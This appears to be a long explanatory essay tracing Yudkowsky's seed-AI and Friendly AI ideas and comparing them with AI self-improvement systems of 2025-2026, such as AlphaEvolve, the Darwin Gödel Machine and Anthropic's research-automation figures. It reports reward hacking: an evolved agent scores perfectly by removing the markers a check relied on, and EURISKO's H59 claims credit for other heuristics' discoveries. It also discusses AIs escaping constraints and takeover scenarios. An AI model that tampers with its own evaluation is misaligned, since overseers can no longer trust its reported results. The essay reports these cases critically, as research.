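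The argument that the AI can ignore the worthless case is sound, but the rest leaves out most of what people would want from such a machine. Suppose the AI considers it equally likely that human survival is good and that it is bad. The two possibilities cancel out, so it has no reason to care whether people live. Knowledge, computing power and freedom from interference remain useful either way. An AI with only interim goals would pursue these and treat people as helpful or unhelpful to its search.

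Yudkowsky planned to give the AI precautions, such as assuming that it could be wrong and not harming humans. He expected it to accept them because its makers would have explained the reasons for them, and to stay cautious until it was superintelligent by comparing the possible harms. A failed change to its own code might shut it down, but a failed change to its goals could be an "unbounded catastrophe". Bostrom preferred to give superintelligences a fundamental value of respect for human rights, which they could revise once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky could accept this as a compromise, but he feared that a built-in goal and an interim version of the same goal would conflict and drive the AI insane.

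Two days later, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Comparative AI disasters*, imagined what would happen if he and Bostrom each built an Elisson. Bostrom's version has a built-in goal of maximizing joy, with no justification attached, and Yudkowsky's has interim goals. At first the two make almost the same choices. Then each discovers that a "goal" is only a convenient way to store a decision instead of working it out again each time, and redesigns its goal system.

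Yudkowsky's AI can translate its interim goals into the new system because it knows the reasoning behind them. Bostrom's AI may decide that a goal without a reason is a mistake left over from the old design. It might then drop the goal, or keep running under whatever new goals its knowledge produces. Yudkowsky had made the same discovery about goals himself that day, and admitted he had been "flat wrong" to expect an AI to keep a goal system until well after it became superintelligent.

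It illustrates well how a design can break when its makers are wrong about its future. But it assumes that an AI would judge its built-in goal by whether that goal is justified. An AI that wanted to maximize joy would judge a new goal system by how much joy it would produce, and would make sure that its goal survived the redesign. Bostrom's AI would discard joy only if it had a stronger desire to have justified goals, and Yudkowsky had not explained where this desire would come from.

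Yudkowsky also believed that interim goals would fail safely. When someone on the list asked in December 1998 what would stop the AI from deciding that life was pointless and turning itself off, he answered, "Absolutely nothing." He thought that an error in the interim reasoning would most likely make the whole argument collapse, and the AI would stop. This is true if the error leaves the AI with no reason to do anything, but an error could also give it a bad reason to act, and then it would keep running.

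In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), Dan Fabulich, a list member at Yale, disputed the first step. He pointed out that a goal can matter to one agent and to nobody else, as his own goals did. Yudkowsky had considered only two possibilities: that meaning is objective, or that there is none. Yudkowsky replied the same day that the published section was out of date and that interim goals no longer depended on objective morality. He said the AI only had to assume that one option was "most correct", and that Fabulich could add "to the AI" after that phrase if he wished.

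The reply fixes the logic but removes what made the scheme reassuring. People can at least hope that a moral truth discovered by every superintelligence would take them into account. They have no such hope if the AI only discovers what is most correct to itself, unless somebody has given it a reason to care about them.

### Why not build a tool?

Towards the end of 1998, a list member named Billy Brown asked why anyone should build a seed AI at all. He agreed with Yudkowsky that people could not impose lasting constraints on a machine that rewrites itself. But he thought this made the project extremely dangerous, and he doubted that human beings were intelligent enough to create a sentient mind. He proposed to use the same design with three changes:

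- The AI would have a single goal, which its users chose, and would stop running when it had achieved it.
- It would have no module for thinking about its own thoughts.
- It could write and modify other programs, but it could not rewrite itself while it was running.

Brown expected the result to be a very powerful tool that would have most of the benefits of a sentient AI and could help people write better AIs. It would improve more slowly than a seed AI, but programmers could build it much sooner, and it might help people enhance their own intelligence before an AI could take over the world.

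Yudkowsky replied that the missing features were too central to intelligence to leave out. He argued that an AI needs subgoals to solve any problem with several steps, and that it might develop them even if nobody programmed them in. It also has to observe its own thinking, and he wrote that EURISKO would "collapse in a heap" if it couldn't. And if the tool suggested improvements to its own code but couldn't reason about itself, it could hardly explain them to the person who had to approve them.

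Yudkowsky thought Brown wanted a machine intelligent enough to be useful but not enough to "wake up", and asked what would happen if it woke up before it became useful. He also doubted that such a tool would help much with human enhancement. He expected the best results to require surgery on infants, so each experiment would take about ten years. He argued that someone would eventually build a seed AI, so what mattered was who built it and when. He asked whether Brown trusted humans more than AIs. The only people Yudkowsky could think of trusting were himself, Mitchell Porter and the novelist Greg Egan.

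Yudkowsky was right that Brown's second change would be difficult, but the third is easier to defend. EURISKO had continued to work after Lenat prevented it from modifying part of its own code. Having a person approve each change to an AI would slow it down without making it useless, and Brown had already accepted slower progress in exchange for safety. Yudkowsky's stronger objection, that a cautious group might lose to a reckless one, was about competition rather than whether the tool would work.

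### Friendly AI

By September 2000, Yudkowsky had partly changed his mind. He now wanted to give the AI default goals to follow if there turned out to be no "meaning of life", while it continued to look for one. He was confident that this would work, mainly because his own goals had the same structure. He had once relied on interim goals alone, and had then added a second set to follow if morality was subjective, without losing the first. This is weak evidence, since he started with a human brain and the AI would not.

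Members of the list were then debating the Sysop, an imagined superintelligence that would run the solar system as an operating system runs a computer. One member, Samantha Atkins, doubted that it could settle human conflicts wisely without having been human. Yudkowsky answered that a seed AI could simulate emotions once it had the code for them, so it would not need to feel them. He also claimed that he could write a complete set of instructions for a Sysop immediately if he had to, though he would have to take dangerous shortcuts and rely temporarily on trustworthy humans. In the same message, he decided to write a page about Friendly AI.

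The page grew to nearly the length of a book. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, by AIs advanced enough to make real-world plans. The definition included AIs far beyond that level. Solutions could not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such solutions would eventually fail. He still thought it safest to assume that nobody could hold an AI by force.

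So he still rejected Asimov's laws, but he now thought an AI's makers had to design it from the beginning to benefit people. In 1998 he had hoped that a mind with accurate beliefs and good reasoning would discover what to do, whatever its makers had left out. He now asked what the makers would have to put in so that it cared about people and could still correct the makers' mistakes.

One of his examples is a planet where people argue bitterly about which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters want the right and the Sinisters want the left, but each group believes its side has fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side was safer and send the cars there. The programmers could therefore be wrong about the facts without making the AI do the wrong thing, as long as they had given it the purpose behind their opinion.

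Few moral disputes separate neatly into a shared purpose and a question of fact, and Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't think of an interesting real dispute that people had argued this way. He therefore wanted the AI to be sensitive to its programmers' intentions as well as their instructions. Ideally, if a later researcher wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, the AI would be wise enough to redesign itself to match.

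Yudkowsky also discussed a familiar story in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and it converts the whole solar system into computers. He pointed out that everyone who hears it knows this would be unfriendly. If an AI could understand whatever lets people make that judgement, its makers might not have to compromise. But an AI could understand the judgement without acting on it, just as a confidence trickster may understand what his victims want and still cheat them. The AI would also have to want what people meant, and this became the central problem of his later work.

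### What Yudkowsky thought he had got wrong

In December 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He was discussing how people's answers become distorted when others keep asking them the wrong question. He did not blame the Extropians, because he thought he would have made the mistake without their arguments. He suspected earlier pressure, including from his parents, had contributed more.

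He gave a longer account in a series of autobiographical blog posts in 2008. As a teenager he had reasoned that if there was an objective morality, a superintelligence would discover and act on it, and that if there was none, nothing would be lost. When he began to doubt this, he added Friendly AI as a backup and continued the same project. He later described this as fighting a rearguard action against the truth, since each new argument ended up supporting the plan he already had.

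By his own account, he finally gave up the early view when he stopped picturing an AI as a mind that would look over its goals and see which were right, and came to think of it as a process that steers the world towards some outcome. Such a process can be extremely good at reaching that outcome and still have no reason to prefer a different one. More intelligence would make it more effective without making it kinder. In 2004 he had already written that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "Artificial Intelligence".

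This argument is better than the one it replaced because it doesn't assume that moral knowledge motivates every mind that has it. It doesn't prove that intelligence never affects goals, though. People can't write down everything they value, so an AI would have to learn some of its goals, and better reasoning might help it do so. But someone would first have to give it the goal of learning them, the step that interim goals had left out.

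### From building AI to making it safe

The institute changed direction slowly. In 2004 Yudkowsky still intended to build a seed AI, but his first technical requirement was now that a precisely specified target stay fixed while the AI rewrote its own goals. The next year, the institute moved to Silicon Valley and made the risks of advanced AI its main focus. From 2006 it held the Singularity Summit, an annual conference partly funded by the investor Peter Thiel. In December 2012 it sold the conference and its own name, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

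MIRI's researchers worked mostly on mathematical questions about how an AI could reason about itself, keep its goals and accept correction. Their work did not include the effort to make programming easier for everyone. If a faster route to superhuman intelligence was also a faster route to disaster, it made no sense to build up an industry and hope good intentions would keep it safe.

By January 2024 MIRI was putting policy and public communication first, and it called for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Yudkowsky now wanted governments to ban AI research together, although in the *Plan* he had prepared to evade any such ban and had warned that trying to suppress a technology only does more damage.

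### Did the movement shape today's AI companies?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres believe that the movement has done much to bring about the race it now warns against. Their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) traces the present ambition to build artificial general intelligence to the seven overlapping ideologies that make up the acronym: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these ideologies inherited ideas about improving humanity from twentieth-century eugenics, and that promises of utopia distract from the harm AI companies do to workers and minorities. They would rather have engineers build systems for well-defined tasks, which people can test properly.

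There is good evidence of social ties between seed AI's proponents and later AI companies. Shane Legg, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, had worked for Goertzel at Webmind. He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Thiel through the Singularity Summit in 2010, and Thiel became one of DeepMind's first investors. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in general AI, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

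The sociologist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh had already replied to an earlier form of the criticism in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They objected that the acronym lumps together people who disagree about politics and AI, and makes them look like part of one conspiracy. Hughes is a left-wing transhumanist who had long argued against the libertarian politics common among the Extropians.

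The movement's influence on who founded and funded the AI companies is much easier to establish than any influence on the technology. Turing and Minsky wanted to build thinking machines decades before the Extropians list existed, and the neural networks behind current systems came mostly from academic and industrial researchers who owed nothing to domdules or Flare.

MIRI's campaign against superhuman AI doesn't fully answer Gebru and Torres's criticism. They place people who promise utopia in the same tradition as those who predict extinction, because both treat an all-powerful machine as the most important thing in humanity's future. But people who share that belief can have opposite effects, depending on whether they raise money to build the machine or try to make building it illegal, and Yudkowsky has done some of both.

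Seed AI is less closely linked to eugenics than transhumanism in general is. Yudkowsky did discuss altering infants' brains in his answer to Brown, and the *Plan*'s forecasts included people "modified as children". But he regarded such methods as a slow alternative, and the project he tried to start was about writing software.

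## How does the proposal compare with AI in 2025 and 2026?

AI systems did a growing share of the work of improving AI in 2025 and 2026, but none was a seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense. Nobody had designed their minds module by module, and they did not understand their own design. They helped mainly by writing code and running experiments for companies, which then trained better models. Yudkowsky's forecast was most accurate about where this work would start, since AI has changed programming more than any other part of AI research.

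### Training in place of design

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, then trained further on tasks such as programming problems. People write the network's structure and the training procedure, but not a module for cause and effect or a symbol for "three". Training sets the model's weights, which are the strengths of its billions of connections, and any information it holds about causes or numbers is spread among them.

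The part of a model that people write can be short. nanoGPT, a small program for training models like OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, defines the network in about 300 lines of code. Programmers have since competed to train a model of this kind to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 82 improvements, which averaged just over 4 per cent each and together made the training 33 times faster. Contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

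Both sides of the 1998 argument about insights can find support here. A few pages of code can get a network learning, as believers in simple principles had hoped, but making it learn efficiently took dozens of small ideas, as Hanson would have expected.

Yudkowsky may still have been right that a working mind is complicated, since a trained network could contain as many specialised parts as he thought a mind needed. But training produces any such parts, so nobody has to know in advance what they are.

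This approach needs a lot of hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010. Moravec, who expected faster computers to make each stage of AI possible, anticipated this better than Yudkowsky did, though the hardware would have achieved little without methods that could use it.

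### Improving a model that nobody fully understands

Yudkowsky planned to explain to Elisson what each of its parts was for. A language model can read the code that trains it, and may have written some of it. But this code describes how to adjust the model's weights, not what each weight does after training. Researchers can trace some of the calculations inside a network, but nobody can explain what all the parts of a model are for.

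Suppose an AI often makes mistakes in long division. A seed AI would find the fault in the module responsible and rewrite that module. With a language model, the person or AI working on it usually has to guess at a remedy, such as more worked examples, then train the model again and test it.

This is much closer to Voss's willingness to use poorly understood algorithms than to Yudkowsky's requirement. It has worked well enough to show that an AI can help improve AI without understanding itself, but it takes a lot of computing power. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10 per cent. An AI that understood its own weights might be able to skip some of those experiments.

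The existing model doesn't usually change, either. The company trains a successor, using more chips, new data, and code that its staff and earlier models wrote. Better models also attract customers and investors, whose money buys the next set of chips. The company therefore improves itself more than any one program does. This fits Damien Sullivan's 1998 description of companies better than it fits Elisson.

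Yudkowsky foresaw part of today's AI business. He had hoped that programming help would pay for his research, and several AI companies now sell that kind of help.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a formal version of a program that rewrites itself. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how a mathematical system can make statements about itself.

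The machine starts with a goal and a set of axioms that describe its own code, its hardware and the available information about its environment. While one part of the program works on the goal, another searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite itself only if it finds a proof that making the change now will serve the goal better than continuing to search for other changes. It can rewrite any part of the program, including the proof search.

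This rule would have stopped EURISKO's H59, which raised its own score by claiming credit for other heuristics' discoveries. No proof could have shown that adding H59's name to a list would help EURISKO discover anything. But the rule also stops most useful changes. A programmer can prove that a lookup table finds the same duplicate names as the two loops in fewer steps. It is much harder to prove that a new testing tool will help a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to work on software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a tool may help one model and hinder another. Nobody has a theory of language models that would let them prove which will happen.

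Researchers therefore replaced the proof with a test, so the newer systems modify themselves without a guarantee that every change is an improvement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on AI that designs optimisation methods, describes a workable Gödel machine as out of reach until powerful language-model agents appeared.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It improves programs by repeatedly changing and testing them, much as Lenat's program did with fleets, but a language model proposes the changes.

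A person first writes a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator, which is code that runs any proposed solution and gives it a score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out what happens next:

- AlphaEvolve takes programs from its database and puts them into a prompt for the language model.
- The model writes changes to the code.
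- The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
- The best correct programs go into the database, which also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

The cycle then repeats. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to mathematics, compares the process to natural selection. Unlike in natural selection, the mutations are far from random, because the language model that produces them was trained on a great deal of human code.

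*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for science, notes that Google DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve to schedule work in data centres, design circuits and speed up matrix multiplication, the main calculation in neural networks. The company reported that the new schedule recovered 0.7 per cent of its worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also made an important piece of code used to train Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut their training time by 1 per cent.

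Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's changes, so this is a case of AI speeding up the training of its successors. But a 1 per cent saving in training time does very little to make the next saving easier to find, and AlphaEvolve did not redesign the models that power it.

It also avoids O'Regan's objection that a program needs a definition of "better" from outside its own code, because a person supplies that definition, though this can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before it guided the search towards valid solutions.

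### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to a seed AI because the program it improves can itself write code. It starts with a coding agent that has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays fixed, but the agent can edit the rest of itself, which is Python code.

In each round, the system chooses an agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few descendants. It analyses the agent's record on past tasks and proposes a new feature, which the agent adds to a copy of its own code. The new agent must show on ten small tasks that it can still edit software, since otherwise it could not modify itself again. If it passes, the system tests it on more tasks and adds it to the archive.

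After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20 per cent for the original. Zhang and colleagues found that the system had given itself better editing tools and had learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. It had also built on agents other than the current best. Two of the winning agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents, so the system would have lost this line if it had kept only the top scorer.

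The experiment included a comparison that Lenat never made with EURISKO's fleets. In one version, the original agent did all the rewriting, so better agents could not use their new abilities to produce the next agents. Progress in this version slowed much sooner, which is good evidence that some of the improvements helped the system find more improvements.

One experiment also provides some evidence of how much the agent's code matters compared with the model. When the experimenters switched to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved only 19 per cent of the problems, while the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. The newer model needed the better tools to perform well. However, people had trained that model, and the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to find the tools.

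Cheating was a problem again, too. In a side experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools when they hadn't. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' check relied on. Like Lenat, the researchers needed an evaluation that the program could not alter.

An agent can score well on programming tasks without being good at producing better programmers. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that tries to measure the second ability directly. It judges an agent partly by the performance of its descendants, so a mediocre agent with excellent descendants can still be rated highly.

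The strongest of these systems in 2026 can also rewrite the procedure for proposing improvements, which was mostly fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine the agent that does a task and the agent that modifies it into one program that can edit both. They wanted this to work outside programming. In their example, an agent that gets better at poetry does not get better at editing its own code as a result.

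They ran the system on tasks such as reviewing research papers and designing rewards for training robots. It gave itself a lasting memory and a way to track its performance over time. They then used the modified improver on a new task, grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems, and it produced better graders than the original improver did. Transferring only the agent that reviewed papers or designed rewards gave almost none of this benefit. The system had therefore learned something general about how to improve agents.

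This is the clearest modern example of the process Yudkowsky described, but most of the machinery was still off limits.

| What could the system change? | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's tools and working methods | Yes | Yes |
| How it decides what to improve | No | Yes |
| Which earlier version it builds on | No | Not in the main experiments |
| The tests that score it | No | No |
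| The language model's weights | No | No |

Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. A fixed language model is likely to limit any self-improving system built on it eventually, because better tools can't make up for every weakness in the model that uses them. Retraining the model would remove that limit, but each attempt would cost far more than changing Python code.

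### Programming came first

Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might surpass people at programming before it matched their general intelligence. The Foresight essay on the codic cortex disagreed, but Yudkowsky has turned out to be closer to right.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test the company runs on its Claude models. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so they don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

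Yudkowsky was right to pick out programming, though his reason was not quite right. A language model has no hand-made codic cortex and receives code as text, which he thought a poor format. It benefits instead from the enormous amount of code that programmers have published, which it can learn from, and from the fact that a computer can automatically check whether a new program works, which makes programming easy to practise.

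Anthropic also describes a milder version of the gap Yudkowsky expected between coding and scientific research. It says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is still much worse at choosing which goals to pursue. The Foresight essay was therefore right to separate the bookkeeping of programming from knowing what a program should be for, even if it underestimated how far an AI could get without human-level judgement.

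### How much of the research does AI do?

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines of code that Anthropic added to its main body of software. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent. People still chose most of the goals and reviewed the results.

The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat smaller, partly because METR had found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps.

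Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how capable Claude appeared. Nolan (2026), reporting on the figures for *Fortune*, noted that the company was preparing to go public. But Anthropic used the same document to argue that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, and it published several results that make Claude look less impressive.

One experiment tested whether Claude could do a whole research project, on how well a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of zero meant the stronger model did only as well as the weak one, and 100 per cent meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers scored about 23 per cent after a week. A team of Claude agents scored 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves,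 but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Another test measured research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether Claude or the researcher had made the better suggestion. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51 per cent of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 per cent of the time.

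Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researchers made poor choices, so this result does not show that Claude had overtaken them. In 127 other cases, when the researcher's choice had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence that Claude's judgement is improving than that it is already as good as a researcher's.

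There is less public information about OpenAI. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from one of its reports, which shows that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise at the end began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers found the agents worth using, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

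AI did less well in METR's test on the nanoGPT competition. Six models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000 on computing, started from a version that people had already improved about 77 times, and they made only small contributions. People had needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1 per cent of speed, although METR considers this figure very uncertain. An AI can greatly improve code that nobody has optimised, as Claude did with its 52-fold gain, and still struggle to find the next 1 per cent when people have already made the easy improvements.

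A very large gain in one kind of work may speed up the whole process only modestly. Suppose half the time needed to develop a new model goes into programming and half into waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, development still takes 55 per cent as long as before. Anthropic has already met such a bottleneck, because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

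### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI contributed enough to AI research to keep progress accelerating by itself. Under their test, progress would be self-sustaining if it kept speeding up after a company stopped adding researchers and chips.

In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which increases the company's research effort, which produces better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

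- **The return to research**, or how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. Algorithms have needed about a third as much computing power each year to reach a given level, while research effort has roughly tripled. This gives a return of about 1.
- **The effect of algorithms on capability.** An improvement of 1 per cent in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, which gives a value of 6.5.
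- **The effect of capability on research effort**, which nobody has measured well.

The product must be greater than 1 for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each extra point on the index would have to increase research effort by at least 15 per cent.

They estimated the actual figure from Anthropic's staff survey. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that it made engineers faster, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. If engineers became four times as productive over those 16 points, their productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point, and the loop's strength was about 0.56, a little over half the strength needed. In the growth law used earlier to explore the 1998 forecasts, k would be below 1, so AI would go on improving with a fixed staff and number of chips, but its percentage growth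 rate would keep falling.

The answer depends heavily on that 9 per cent. It may be too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and because researchers who are four times as productive do not get four times as many chips for experiments. But it may also understate the recent effect, because it is an average over a period when Claude was improving quickly. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have been about 19 per cent a point, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

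Their estimate of the return to research may also be out of date. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that the agents had become much more useful, but it also means that research effort was growing faster than before. Unless algorithms improved faster to match, the return on that effort was falling.

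The feedback could also weaken over time. In the example of programming and experiments, even infinitely fast programming would only halve development time. Progress would spurt and then stall until someone sped up the experiments. Yudkowsky predicted similar bottlenecks in 1998, though he expected an AI to stall because it didn't understand its own architecture. Cunningham and colleagues are more concerned about shortages of computing power and data, and about kinds of research that AI can't yet help with.

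Other writers consider the loop already under way. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on the automation of AI research, says that the leading American AI companies have begun to automate large parts of their work. It expects their effective workforces to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, mostly AI agents whose only objective is to make themselves smarter. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as "instrumental in creating itself", which *The Recursive Loop* treats as official confirmation that the loop is under way.

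Much of this disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. METR (2026), a note that shares two authors with the paper, observes that people such as Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy apply the term to any feedback from a model to its successors. Anthropic reserves it for AI that can design and build its successor without people. Cunningham records that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has since distinguished a "maximalist" version of this kind from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies merely become more and more productive. The prosaic version has probably begun, although by the loosest definition chip engineers were already practising recursive self-improvement in the 1990s.

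Researchers also disagree about what would happen if AI took over the rest of the research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years, because better software led to better hardware and a richer economy paid for more of both. The infinite value is not a literal forecast, as with the 1996 doubling series. The simulation assumes that AI already does all software research, so its result doesn't contradict the finding that the present feedback is too weak.

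Forecasters differ about how soon that might be. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In an August 2025 pilot study by METR, experts gave a 20 per cent chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029, and a group with strong forecasting records gave 8 per cent. Clark and the METR participants were forecasting different events, and the METR study came before most of the gains in Anthropic's figures.

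AI companies could narrow the disagreement by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues would also like the companies to run a randomised trial that gives some research teams a more capable model than others. This would directly measure the least reliable number in their calculation, instead of relying on engineers' guesses about how much slower they would be without AI.
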